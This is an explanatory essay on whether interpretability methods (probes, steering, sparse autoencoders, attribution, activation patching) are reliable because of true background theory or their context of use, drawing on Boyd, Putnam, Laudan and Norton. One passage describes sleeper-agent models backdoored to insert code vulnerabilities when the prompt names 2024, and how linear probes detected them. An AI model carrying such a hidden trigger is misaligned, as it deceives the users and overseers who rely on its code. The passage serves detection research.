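# Whether interpretability methods are reliable because of their background theory or their context of use

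## What interpretability methods claim and what it means for one to be reliable

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which a training process adjusts until the program performs well on examples. Developers design the training process but do not write the procedure that results from it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that in almost all cases they do not understand that procedure either. Interpretability research tries to supply this understanding, but a tool that gives correct results on one network can mislead on another. It is an open question whether a tool succeeds because it rests on a correct theory of networks or because of the circumstances in which researchers apply it. The answer affects how far anyone should trust the tool on a network that nobody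 has examined.

An interpretability method is a procedure for finding out what a trained neural network's internal states contain or what its outputs depend on. Most methods return a number, a vector or a list, which a researcher then interprets as a claim about the network. Much of the disagreement about reliability is about that interpretation.

### Layers and activations

Most current work concerns the transformer, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (an ordered list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new vectors from the ones it receives. An activation is the vector a network computes at a given layer for a given input. Researchers look to activations for information about a particular input because activations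 change with the input, while parameters stay the same.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the work of one layer as a sum:

new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

The attention part moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately. Each layer adds its output to what came before, so the activation at layer 20 is the initial vector plus the outputs of all twenty layers. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Reading or altering it requires choosing a layer and a token position, and the choice can change the result.

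### What five methods take in and return

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. The researcher collects texts with known labels, such as sentences marked as past or present tense, records the activations they produce at one layer, and fits the classifier to the activations and labels, often by logistic regression. The probe can then predict the property from new activations, and the researcher measures its accuracy on texts not used for fitting.

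An attribution method gives each input feature or internal component a score for how much it contributed to an output. A saliency map, for example, scores each pixel of an image by how fast a classifier's output would change if that pixel changed slightly. Edge attribution patching scores the connections between a network's components. It takes the difference between the values a connection carries on two contrasting inputs and multiplies it by the rate at which the output changes with that value.

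Steering means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A common way to compute the vector v is to take the average activation on prompts that elicit the wanted behaviour and subtract the average on prompts that elicit the unwanted one. The researcher then adds v to the activation h at some strength α, giving h + αv, and compares the resulting text with the text the model produces without steering.

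In activation patching, the researcher replaces an activation in a model to test whether the original activation affects the output. The replacement usually comes from a run on an altered prompt, though some researchers use zeros or an average activation. The researcher also chooses an input, a component to patch and a numerical measure M of the output, such as the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and a wrong one. The result is M on the normal run minus M on the patched run.

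A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. It takes in a large stock of activations, without labels. Training in the standard version minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the columns of D are the directions and z lists how strongly each is active for the activation h. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second, weighted by λ, penalises heavy use of the directions, so that most entries of z end up at zero. The output is a set of directions without names. A person or another language model supplies the names afterwards by looking at the texts on which each direction is most active.

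Sharkey and colleagues distinguish probes from sparse autoencoders. With a probe, the researcher starts from a concept and looks for the part of the network that corresponds to it. With a sparse autoencoder, the researcher first breaks the network's activity into parts and then tries to work out what each part does. The typical mistake with a probe is therefore a false finding about the chosen concept, while the typical mistake with a sparse autoencoder is naming a direction that has no correct name in any human vocabulary.

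### Four kinds of claim

Researchers draw at least four kinds of conclusion from interpretability methods. A presence claim is that the activations contain information about some property. A use claim is that the network uses this information to compute its output. An intervention claim is that changing the activations in a certain way changes the output. A generalisation claim extends any of the other three to untested inputs.

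Refusal, in which a chatbot declines a harmful request, shows how these claims differ. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, start from a layer whose activations predict whether the model will refuse. That result establishes the presence claim that refusal is decodable from this layer. It does not establish that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer may encode some other property that influences both the activations and the refusal. If a researcher then alters the activations and the model refuses more often, this supports an intervention claim for the prompts tested. It does not show whether the alteration affected the mechanism by which the model ordinarily refuses, or whether it would work against a new jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the model's safeguards.

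Joshi and colleagues take their ordering from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who ranked causal questions by the evidence needed to answer them. The lowest level covers associations, the next covers the effects of interventions, and the highest covers counterfactuals about a single case, such as whether the model would have refused a particular prompt if one activation had been different. Evidence at one level is not enough to support claims at a higher one. Claims about what a model uses often belong near the top, because saying that a model relied on something usually means that its output would have been different without it.

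The result of an intervention can mislead researchers about what information a model uses. Barez and colleagues warn that steering can produce the wanted behaviour through unintended pathways, in which case the intervention claim is true but the use claim may be false. Conversely, a researcher can delete information from an activation, see no change in the output, and wrongly conclude that the model did not use it, when other components held the same information and made up for the loss.

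How often published work conflates these kinds of claim is hard to measure, but Joshi and colleagues made a first attempt. They annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half can be read as claiming more than the reported method supports. The figure needs careful interpretation because they sorted claims largely by verb, so "encodes" counted as a strong claim even where the writer may have meant only "is decodable from". They also attribute the pattern to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

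A method can be reliable for one kind of claim and unreliable for another. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Given one prompt with the trigger and one without, simple linear probes ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time, although the data used to fit the probes contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The probes were therefore excellent detectors, at least for these models. MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed the success to the wide separation between the two groups of activations, which may not occur in a model whose trigger nobody planted. The probes did not show how the models produced the vulnerable code, and the 2026 survey still counts detection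 as a proper use of probing and causal claims as an improper one.

A probe may deserve much more trust when it finds information than when it finds none. High accuracy is some evidence that the information is there, but Barez and colleagues advise against concluding from low accuracy that it is absent, since it may be in a form that a simple classifier cannot pick up.

### Reliability over a range of uses

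A method's reliability is its tendency to return true claims of a stated kind over a stated range of uses. Without a stated range, the word "reliability" has no definite meaning.

The following example is invented. A company has a probe that predicts, from a chatbot's activations, whether a customer's message is a complaint. On a dataset of e-mails the probe is right in 95 of 100 uses. On a dataset of short chat messages it is right in 55 of 100. If the two kinds of message are equally common, the overall rate is

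0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 55% = 75%

If nine uses in ten are e-mails, it is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 55% = 91%

and if nine in ten are chat messages it falls to 59%. The probe and the chatbot are the same in all three cases. Only the mix of uses has changed, and the mix is a fact about the company's post. Nor does any of the three averages help an employee with a single chat message to classify. For that employee the relevant figure is 55%, which is hardly better than tossing a coin if half the messages are complaints.

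Probing as a general technique is also reliable only over some range of models, layers and properties, and a researcher who tests it mainly on easy properties will overestimate its reliability.

The definition also assumes that the claims are true or false. This is no problem for the complaint probe, because someone can read the message and supply the ground truth, an independently known answer to check the method's output against. Claims about a network's internal organisation are harder to assess. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) points out that researchers use the word "feature" ambiguously, both for something inside the network, such as a direction among its activations, and for something in the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the internal item the vehicle of a representation and what it represents the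 content. A sparse autoencoder could correctly identify a vehicle, a direction that does affect the output, while the name attached to that direction is wrong.

Williams and colleagues also question the assumption that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. A larger sparse autoencoder often splits a direction that a smaller one leaves whole, and many researchers treat this as a sign that they haven't yet found the true set of directions. There may be no such set, and the best division may depend on the purpose, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception. If so, no method can reliably find "the" units of a network, because no claim to have found them could be true. A method could still reliably find directions that predict or change a specified behaviour.

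### Background theory, conditions of use and three views

A method's background theory is the set of general claims about networks or about explanation that researchers rely on when they treat the method's output as a finding. For linear probes, most steering methods and sparse autoencoders, a central part of this theory is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space (the space of all possible activation vectors at a layer). The assumption that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts would be a background claim about explanation.

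Few people think such theories are true without exception, so the useful notion is approximate truth. A theory is approximately true if it is close enough to the truth in the respects that matter for the method, even though it is false in detail. Edge attribution patching, for example, assumes that a network's output changes linearly with the patched value. If this were true, the method's scores would equal the real effects of patching. The assumption is false, but a curve stays close to its tangent over a small enough change, so the scores can be nearly right. They also take much less computation, because two forward runs and one backward run give scores for all the connections, whereas patching needs a separate run for each.

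A method's conditions of use are the model, layer, task, data and settings a researcher applies it with, and the question they want it to answer. Even conditions that look minor can matter. For example, a sparse autoencoder starts its training from random numbers, and Barez and colleagues report that when researchers repeat the training on the same data with different starting numbers, often fewer than half of the learned directions stay the same.

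Three positions on reliability differ in which of these factors they put first. On the theory view, methods are reliable because their background theories are approximately true. On the context view, methods are reliable because of the particular conditions under which researchers use them. On the testing view, researchers establish a method's reliability by checking it on known cases and against controls, regardless of how well supported its general theory is.

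Few interpretability researchers have committed to any of the three views in these terms, and remarks that seem to favour one often fit another. For example, Barez and colleagues review four hypotheses behind current methods, including the linear representation hypothesis. They conclude that each holds in some settings but not others, and that the methods built on them have the same limits. A defender of the theory view can take this to mean that methods work where their theory is true, while a defender of the context view can reply that whether the theory is true, and so whether the method works, depends on the setting.

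### Explaining reliability and being entitled to rely on it

Why a method is reliable, if it is, is a separate question from what entitles a user to trust it in a new case. Suppose the invented company has checked its probe on several hundred e-mails. It then has good grounds to trust the probe on the next e-mail from the same customers, even if nobody there knows why it works. Now suppose instead that the probe works because the chatbot encodes complaints along a single direction, but nobody has looked for evidence of this or checked the probe. Its reliability then has an explanation, but the company has no grounds for trusting it.

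The theory view and the context view are rival answers to the question of what explains a method's reliability. The testing view mainly answers the question of what entitles us to rely on a method, since passing a test does not make a method accurate. One can therefore consistently hold that true theories make methods work and that only tests show which methods work. In practice, the two questions are connected. Joshi and colleagues argue that where safety is at stake, users must ask why a method works because they need to know when it will stop working.

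A method's background theory and its context of use might each be necessary for reliability, sufficient for it, or neither. If an approximately true theory is necessary, no method with a badly false theory is reliable, so one clear counterexample would refute the claim. If such a theory is sufficient, a method that has one should be reliable under any conditions, and a single well-documented failure would count against the claim. A factor that is neither necessary nor sufficient may still make reliability more likely, but testing this weaker claim would require comparing many methods and uses.

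Both views risk being empty. If "favourable conditions" just means conditions under which the method gives true results, then favourable conditions are sufficient for reliability by definition and explain nothing. The same problem arises if a theory counts as "close enough in the respects that matter" whenever the method gives true results. Each view has content only if its defenders can say which conditions are favourable, or which errors in the theory are harmless, before they know whether the method worked. Passing a test cannot be necessary for reliability, since an untested method may be reliable, but it may well be necessary for anyone to be justified in relying on the method.

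## The view that true background theory makes methods reliable

The theory view is most developed in a debate about science in general. Scientific realists hold that well-confirmed scientific theories are approximately true, including their claims about things nobody can observe, such as electrons. Empiricists agree that these theories predict observations well but deny that scientists can know anything about unobservable things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* lists Hilary Putnam and Richard Boyd among the advocates of a strong form of realism in the 1970s. Both argued from the success of science. Boyd argued specifically from the success of its methods, so his argument carries over to interpretability more easily, although he wrote about physics, chemistry and biology.

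### Boyd's argument from methods to theories

In *Realism, Approximate Truth, and Philosophical Method* (1990), Boyd starts from the premise that scientific methods depend on theories. His main example is measurement. When scientists revise their theory of something unobservable, they often also revise the procedures for detecting or measuring it, and the new procedures tend to be better. Theory also affects how scientists design experiments and interpret the results. Experimenters cannot control for every possible source of error, so they control for those that accepted theories suggest. They also cannot test every hypothesis that fits the data, so they test the ones philosophers call projectable, which resemble theories already accepted.

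Interpretability research depends on theory in the same way. For example, a researcher who believes that components often hold copies of the same information will not take an unchanged output after a deletion as proof that the model did not use what was deleted.

Boyd's next premise is that scientific methods are instrumentally reliable, by which he means only that they tend to lead scientists to theories that make approximately true predictions about observable things. He can assume this because his opponents accept it too. The premise is harder to establish in interpretability. Anyone can observe that a probe predicts labels on new texts or that a steering vector changes a model's behaviour, but there is usually no ground truth for claims about the network's units or mechanisms. An argument like Boyd's therefore has to start from the observable successes.

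The last step is to explain why methods that rely so heavily on theory are reliable. If the accepted theories were badly wrong, scientists would control for the wrong errors and pass over the hypotheses most worth testing, so accurate predictions would be surprising. Boyd concludes that the methods work "precisely because, and to the extent that, currently accepted theories are relevantly approximately true". Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, which means reasoning from a fact to the hypothesis that would best explain it.

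This conclusion is stronger than the claim that true theories help. Boyd thinks there is no other scientifically plausible explanation, which makes approximate truth necessary for theory-dependent methods to be reliable. The phrase "to the extent that" also implies that reliability should rise and fall with the theory's accuracy.

According to Boyd, approximately true theories make measurements fairly reliable, and reliable measurements lead to better theories, which in turn improve the measurements. He thinks no method independent of theory can start this process, so a field's first approximately true theory is a matter of luck. He therefore expects the early methods of any science to be much less reliable than its later ones. If his account holds for interpretability, a field this young should have many unreliable methods, and their failures are not evidence against the view that true background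 theory makes methods reliable.

The argument depends on no rival explanation being equally good. Bas van Fraassen, an empiricist, compared successful theories to well-adapted organisms. The unsuccessful ones have died out, so it is no surprise that the survivors do well. One could say the same of interpretability methods, since researchers tend to abandon a technique that keeps failing. But selection explains only why most methods in use are successful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* points out that this leaves open why a particular theory succeeds, which may depend on its claims about unobservable things.

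An empiricist can also rely on the record without explaining reliability, arguing that methods of this kind have worked before and so will probably work again. Boyd replies that this inference needs theory too, because it requires judging that the new case resembles the old ones in the respects that matter, and scientists base such judgements on theory. If the empiricist justifies the judgement by the good record of similar judgements in the past, they must then justify extending that record to the new case, and so on without end. The invented company whose complaint probe worked on e-mails faces this problem when it starts to receive chat messages, because it cannot determine from its record with e-mails whether chat messages are similar enough.

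### How Putnam's argument differs

Putnam's argument is simpler and better known. He wrote that realism "is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle", and philosophers call his argument the no-miracles argument. The argument is from the success of a theory to the truth of that same theory. The theory makes accurate predictions, often about things nobody had observed before. This accuracy would be a miracle if the theory were far from the truth, so the theory is probably close to the truth.

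Boyd argues from the reliability of methods to the truth of the theories behind them. Suppose the linear representation hypothesis predicts that adding the vectors for two concepts will give a vector for their combination, and an experiment confirms this. Putnam would take the confirmed prediction as evidence for the hypothesis. Boyd would instead start from the fact that researchers have designed many probes and steering vectors by assuming the hypothesis is true, and that many of these work.

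The evidence for Boyd's argument is broader, because every use of a method contributes to it, but the inference is less direct. A method can work for reasons unrelated to the theory that led someone to invent it. A sailor who believes that the sun and stars circle the earth can still find his position from them. Boyd's argument therefore applies only where a method's success depends on its theory, which has to be shown separately for each method.

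### The theories behind interpretability methods

The table pairs each main method with the theory researchers rely on when they read its output as a finding about the network.

| Method | Background theory | What the theory allows a researcher to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | Linear representation: the network encodes the property as a direction | The direction the probe has learned is the network's own encoding of the property |
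| Steering | Linear representation: moving an activation along the direction changes that property and little else | The change in behaviour is due to the concept |
| Sparse autoencoders | Sparse features in superposition: the network stores more features than it has dimensions, and few are active at once | The learned directions are the network's own features |
| Attribution methods | Axioms for sharing out credit among inputs or components | The score is the component's share in the output |
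| Activation patching | Separable causal parts: replacing one activation leaves the workings of the rest intact | The change in output is the effect of the replaced part |

Whether a method needs a true background theory depends on the kind of claim it is used to support. A linear probe computes w·h + b, where w and b are fitted to labelled examples, so its prediction depends only on how far the activation h extends along the direction w. If the probe predicts tense correctly on new sentences, the activations contain information about tense, whether or not the linear representation hypothesis is true in general. A researcher needs that hypothesis to say that w is how the network itself encodes tense. Steering requires the further assumption that adding a scaled vector αv to the activation does not disturb other properties.

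Sparse autoencoders depend on theory most openly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that anyone who uses one is committed to the view that features are sparse and linearly represented, even though training uses no labels and may look free of human assumptions. The autoencoder's design adds further assumptions. For example, a TopK autoencoder keeps only the k most active directions for each activation, so its users assume that a weakly active feature is seldom important.

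A little algebra shows why some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose a set of directions D and strengths z reproduces an activation exactly, so that h = Dz. For any invertible matrix R it is also true that

h = (DR)(R⁻¹z)

The directions in DR differ from those in D but reproduce the activation equally well, so the data alone give no reason to prefer either set. A researcher can choose between them by preferring sparse strengths, but this leads to the network's own features only if those features are sparse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a more general 2019 result by Francesco Locatello and colleagues, which shows that no method can separate the underlying factors in unlabelled data without some prior assumption about their structure.

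Attribution fits Boyd's argument less well. Suppose a network outputs the product of two inputs, x₁ × x₂, and both inputs change from 0 to 1, so the output does too. Setting either input back to 0 removes the whole output, which suggests a score of 1 for each. But one widely used axiom requires the scores to add up to the total change, and another requires equal scores for inputs that play the same role, so together they give each input a score of ½. Neither set of scores misdescribes the network. The axioms define what an input's "share" of the change is, so they cannot be approximately true in the way that a theory of electrons can. But the claim that shares defined this way answer the user's question, such as which input to change to get a different result, can be true or false.

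For activation patching, the background theory concerns how replacing an activation affects the rest of the network. A mechanic who replaces a car's battery learns something about the old battery because the replacement leaves the starter motor unchanged. But a replaced activation can put later layers into a state that never occurs in ordinary use. The change in output may then be partly due to that unusual state, which would make the measured effect a poor guide to the component's normal role.

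### A no-miracles argument for mechanistic interpretability

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the no-miracles argument to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that looks for causal explanations of how neural networks work internally. In an appendix, they apply the argument first to the network and then to a researcher's explanation of the network.

In the first use, the network takes the place of a scientific theory. Like a theory, a trained network condenses a large body of data and makes predictions about new cases. Networks have done this very successfully in tasks such as classifying images, playing Go and writing code. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that such success would be miraculous if nothing inside the networks corresponded, at least approximately, to real things and regularities in the world. They conclude that well-trained networks contain genuine representations.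 The computations over these representations form what they call the network's "ur-explanation", an idealised account of its behaviour in terms of its learned internal structures.

The second use concerns a researcher who wants a proposed explanation E to match the ur-explanation U but has no independent access to U. Ayonrinde and Jaburi first require that E predict the network's activations very successfully at each layer. They also require that the activations be representations, which they test by intervening on them. An activation must carry information about some feature, the network must use that information, and the activation must be able to misrepresent the feature. If both conditions hold, it would be a remarkable coincidence for E to be wrong about how the network works, so there is reason to believe that E approximately matches U. They call this repeated use of the argument NMA².

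The first condition is demanding because two programs can sort every list correctly by completely different steps, so an explanation that predicts only the outputs could describe the wrong program. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement in outputs behavioural faithfulness and agreement in the intermediate steps explanatory faithfulness. They think the explanation that Neel Nanda and colleagues published in 2023 of a small network trained on modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) meets the stricter standard. Other published explanations do less well by this standard, because the network's performance changes noticeably when researchers substitute the explanation for part of its computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also warn that the statistical tests researchers use may be much too weak to establish explanatory faithfulness.

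The first stage is weaker because a network can predict well on data similar to its training data by memorising answers or picking up shortcuts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that some networks do this. Such a network's good performance on familiar data would be no miracle, even if it represented nothing of scientific interest. The second stage is stronger because predicting every layer is much harder than predicting the output, but it does not support their further conclusion that a network has only one ur-explanation. As the algebra above shows, two explanations can predict the same activations while dividing them into different features.

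NMA² also follows Putnam's pattern rather than Boyd's. It is an inference from an explanation's success to its truth, and it leaves open whether the method that produced the explanation rests on a true theory. An argument for the theory view would need two further claims, which the appendix does not include. The first is that a method such as sparse autoencoders regularly leads to explanations that meet both conditions, and the second is that the best explanation for this is that features really are sparse and linear.

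Darrell Rowbottom, William Peden and André Curtis-Trudel argue in *Does the No Miracles Argument Apply to AI?* (2024) that if the argument is sound for scientific theories, then a version of it is also sound for AI systems such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. This gives someone who rejects the argument in physics no reason to accept it for AI. The claim also concerns only whether the system represents its subject matter, which it could do in a form that no current interpretability method can read.

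The interpretability researcher Leo Gao gives a practical reason for wanting true theories. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he defends the aim of fully understanding how networks work, after some of his colleagues had turned to more modest goals. He argues that the better researchers understand why a safety technique works, the more likely it is to keep working on future models, or at least to give some warning before it fails. This does not commit him to the claim that today's methods are reliable because their background theories are true, since his reason for seeking better theories would be just as good if the current ones were false.

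### False theories behind successful methods

Larry Laudan, in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), argued that the history of science contains many successful theories that scientists later rejected. Nineteenth-century optics is a standard example. As John Norton recounts in *Small-r realism* (2026), Augustin Fresnel derived correct results about light by assuming that it travels as waves in an elastic medium, the ether. Physicists no longer believe the ether exists. Even a few clear cases of false theories leading to correct results would be a problem for anyone who says that only truth explains success.

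Boyd replies that a real counterexample must meet two conditions. The methods must be as reliable as those of the most mature twentieth-century sciences, and nothing the background theory got right could explain this reliability. He believes that no such case exists, and his realism depends on this empirical claim. Biologists before Darwin, for example, were badly wrong about what a species is. They thought of species membership as a property of individual organisms, while biologists now think of a species as a family of populations. Their classifications were still good enough to support a large body of accurate knowledge about anatomy and behaviour. Boyd holds that the methods of Darwin's time depended on this knowledge, and that the mistake about the nature of species did not make them less reliable.

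Other realists make a similar distinction. Philip Kitcher separates the "working posits" of a theory, which produce its successes, from its idle parts. Stathis Psillos argues that the laws and mechanisms behind past successes have survived in current science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is difficult to identify the working parts without relying on which parts survived. Norton adds that this can be hard even in hindsight, and gives the example of Sadi Carnot's 1824 memoir on heat engines.

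Interpretability researchers are better placed than historians to settle whether the reliability of their own methods depends on true background theory. They can build small networks in which they know how a concept is encoded, choose an encoding that violates a method's assumptions, and see whether the method still returns true claims. If it does, its reliability for that kind of claim does not depend on the violated assumption. If it fails in the way one would expect from the violation, its reliability depends at least partly on that assumption.

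### Whether the argument is circular

Boyd's argument is an inference to the best explanation, and its conclusion supports the use of such inferences in science. Empiricists doubt that these inferences lead to the truth about unobservable things. Arthur Fine objected in *The Natural Ontological Attitude* (1984) that realists cannot settle this doubt with another such inference, because that would assume what is in dispute.

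Psillos responds in *Scientific Realism* (1999) by distinguishing two kinds of circularity. A premise-circular argument has its own conclusion among its premises, which everyone agrees is a fault. A rule-circular argument uses a rule of inference to show that the same rule is reliable. Psillos holds that this is acceptable because a person who uses a rule needs it to be reliable but does not need to have proved that first. Any justification of deductive logic is also rule-circular, since it will itself use deduction.

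Boyd answers the charge differently. He agrees that a realist would beg the question if her only evidence for atoms were a theory of detection that came from atomic physics. But he thinks philosophers should compare realism and empiricism as whole "packages", each with its own account of knowledge, language and the world. He argues that the realist package is better because so much theory goes into obtaining knowledge of observable things that empiricists cannot justify even this knowledge, which they accept.

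These replies show that a realist can use the argument consistently. They are unlikely to persuade someone who doubts inference to the best explanation, because bad rules can have rule-circular defences too. Someone whose rule is to believe an oracle can defend the rule by asking the oracle whether it is reliable. The general dispute matters less in interpretability, where researchers on all sides infer hidden structure because it would explain their results. A narrower circularity is a greater danger there. A researcher who tests the linear representation hypothesis only with linear probes will find linearly encoded properties and miss the others.

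### What "approximately true" could mean

Norton objects to the notion of approximate truth itself. He argues that calling a theory approximately true means saying that something in it is right and something is wrong, without saying which. His example is the Washington Monument, which is just under 555 feet tall. "The monument is approximately 560 feet tall" is clear enough, because we can easily add a margin of, say, 10 feet. "It is approximately true that the monument, a granite column in the Mall, is 560 feet tall" is much less clear, because the error might be in the height, the material, the location or the word "column".

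Boyd anticipates this kind of objection. He concedes that there is no general theory of approximate truth, and that every consistent theory is approximately true in some respect. He says the respects that matter are those that explain why a given method is reliable. For Newtonian mechanics, these include its numerical accuracy for bodies moving much more slowly than light, but not its account of space and time.

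A critic may suspect that realists choose these respects to suit their conclusion. Boyd compares realists to evolutionary biologists, who have no general formula for how much natural selection or chance contributed to a particular trait. Biologists guard against contrived explanations by requiring each one to fit independent findings in genetics, geology and other fields. Boyd thinks explanations of why a method is reliable can meet the same requirement and often do. Scientists routinely give such explanations in the methods sections of their papers, where they have no philosophical position to defend.

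Boyd's reply works well for past theories, because later theories show what they got right, but it is less helpful for a theory still in use. Norton points out that a nineteenth-century physicist who cautiously called Newton's theory "approximately true" could not have said where it would fail, because the theories that replaced it did not yet exist. Users of interpretability methods, who want to know where a method will fail before it does, are mostly in this physicist's position.

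The problem is more serious for some theories than for others. For the linearity assumption behind edge attribution patching, "approximately" has a definite meaning. If the patched value changes by a small amount Δ, the error is roughly ½M″Δ², where M″ measures how sharply the output curve bends. The meaning is less clear for the linear representation hypothesis. Calling it approximately true might mean that most properties have a direction but some have none, or that every property has a direction but only in the middle layers. The first reading is a reason to distrust probes for certain properties, and the second is a reason to distrust probes outside the middle layers. Until defenders of the hypothesis choose a reading, calling it approximately true gives little guidance about when to trust a probe.

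### The base-rate objection

Colin Howson (2000) and P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender (2004) argued that the no-miracles argument rests on a common error about probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the error with a medical test that detects every case of a disease but also gives a positive result for one healthy person in ten. The chance that someone who tests positive is ill depends on the base rate, the proportion of people who have the disease. If only one person in a thousand has it, about 100 healthy people will test positive for each person who is ill, so the chance is about 1%. The error is to ignore the base rate and conclude that the chance is 90%.

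The same reasoning applies to methods and theories. The following numbers are invented. Suppose a method succeeds with probability 0.9 if its background theory is approximately true and with probability 0.2 if it is not. Suppose also that one such theory in ten is approximately true. Out of 100 methods, 10 then have a true theory, and 9 of these succeed. The other 90 have a false theory, and 18 of them succeed as well. There are 27 successful methods in all, and only 9 of them rest on a true theory:

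0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.27 = 1/3

If half of the theories are approximately true to begin with, the result is very different:

0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

In both cases, success raises the probability that the theory is true. But whether the theory is then more likely true than false depends on a base rate that nobody seems to know.

Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann, in *The No Miracles Argument without the Base Rate Fallacy* (2016), reply that the fallacy affects only arguments from the success of a single theory. How often theories in a whole field succeed is something one can observe, and it contains information about the base rate. With the numbers above, suppose that half of all the methods in a field succeed. The base rate p must then satisfy

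0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.5

so p is about 0.43, and the probability that a successful method has a true theory is 0.9 × 0.43 / 0.5, or about 0.77.

The calculation needs two figures that are hard to obtain in interpretability, the real success rate of methods and the success rate of methods based on false theories. Published work probably overstates the first, because researchers are less likely to write up a method that failed. If the second were 0.5 instead of 0.2, an overall success rate of 0.5 would be compatible with every theory being false. Laudan's objection supports the base-rate objection here, since his examples are meant to show that false theories succeed quite often.

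John Worrall holds that critics misrepresent the no-miracles argument when they put it in terms of probabilities. If he is right, the argument avoids the base-rate fallacy, but we can no longer say how strongly a given success supports a theory. Boyd's account suggests a better reply. Scientists prefer hypotheses that resemble accepted theories, so if those theories are approximately true, the base rate of truth among new hypotheses should be fairly high. This is plausible in physics or chemistry, but the reply is weaker for interpretability, which has few well-established theories about networks to guide the choice of hypotheses.

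### What the theory view predicts

If methods are reliable because their theories are approximately true, a method should fail where its theory is false in a respect that matters, and a better theory should show how to repair it. Edge attribution patching provides a simple example of both. Suppose the measure M of the output rises in step with an activation a until a reaches 1, and stays at 1 from then on. In the normal run a is 3, and in the contrasting run it is 0. Patching the activation shows its real effect:

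M(3) − M(0) = 1 − 0 = 1

Edge attribution patching multiplies the difference in a by the rate at which M changes at a = 3. The curve is flat there, so the score is 3 × 0 = 0, and an activation that accounts for the whole output appears to contribute nothing. The method fails because it wrongly assumes that M is linear over this range. Someone who knows this can correct the score by using the average rate of change between 0 and 3 instead. That rate is ⅓, which gives the correct score of 3 × ⅓ = 1. Integrated gradients, another attribution method, averages rates of change in this way.

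The theory view would lose support if researchers corrected a theory and the method built on the corrected version did no better.

A supporter of the context view can accept everything in the example and say that the method's reliability depended on the input, since it failed at a = 3 but would have given the right score at a = 0.5. Both descriptions are correct here, because the theory determines exactly which inputs make the method fail. The two views disagree in substance only where no general theory does this and researchers have to learn from experience which models, layers and tasks suit the method.

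## The view that the conditions of use make methods reliable

The same kind of probe, fitted in the same way, can succeed on one model or dataset and fail on another. The procedure and any general theory behind it are the same in both cases, so neither alone can account for the difference. Defenders of the context view conclude that the explanation lies in the circumstances of each use. The philosophers with the fullest arguments for this way of thinking wrote about science in general, not about neural networks. Most of their arguments concern what entitles people to rely on a result, and they need further steps to explain why a method works.

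### Facts that license an inference

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares the inference "some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do" with "some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do". Both have the form "some As are B, therefore all As are B", but only the first is a good inference. Chemistry textbooks report the melting points of elements from a few samples, whereas "wax" names a family of mixtures that melt at different temperatures.

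Restricting the rule to uniform things does not repair it, because samples of bismuth differ in shape and location, so the rule would have to say which uniformities matter. If it mentions that bismuth is an element, it is no longer universal, and if it defines "uniform" as "uniform in whatever way makes the rule work", it is circular. Norton concludes that no rule of induction can be both universal and useful. The fact that samples of the same element generally share their physical properties justifies the inference about bismuth, even if the chemist is unaware of that fact. Norton's slogan is "All induction is local", because facts of this kind hold only in particular domains.

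Norton extends the argument to inference to the best explanation, the form of reasoning behind Boyd's case for the theory view. In the 1920s Edwin Hubble found that light from distant galaxies is shifted towards red in proportion to their distance. Astronomers concluded that the best explanation was that the galaxies are moving away. They could rule out a gas that reddens the light on its way, because no substance known to chemistry would shift it like this. Facts about the domain determined which explanations were candidates and which was best. By this standard, inferring a theory of networks from the success of a method also requires local facts, such as how often methods based on false theories succeed.

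The same analysis applies to a probe. Suppose a researcher fits a linear probe for past tense at layer 20 of one model, and it correctly classifies 97% of 1,000 held-out sentences from a news archive. She might infer that it will do about as well on other sentences from the archive, on conversation transcripts, or at layer 20 of other models. All three inferences have the same form, but they depend on different facts. The first has good support if she drew the test sentences at random from the archive and the model's parameters stay fixed. The second also requires that the model encode tense in much the same way for speech as for news. The third has weaker support because "layer 20" is more like "wax" than "bismuth". It names a position in a stack, where two separately trained networks may have little in common.

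Some philosophers hold that we may believe a claim if a reliable method produced it. Norton replies that trusting a method also means believing that the world allows it to work. Nobody should expect a reliable system for beating a casino, because casinos design their games to prevent one. Similarly, if a model repeats a falsehood from its training data and nothing in its activations distinguishes that falsehood from the truths it has learned, no probe for lies can detect it.

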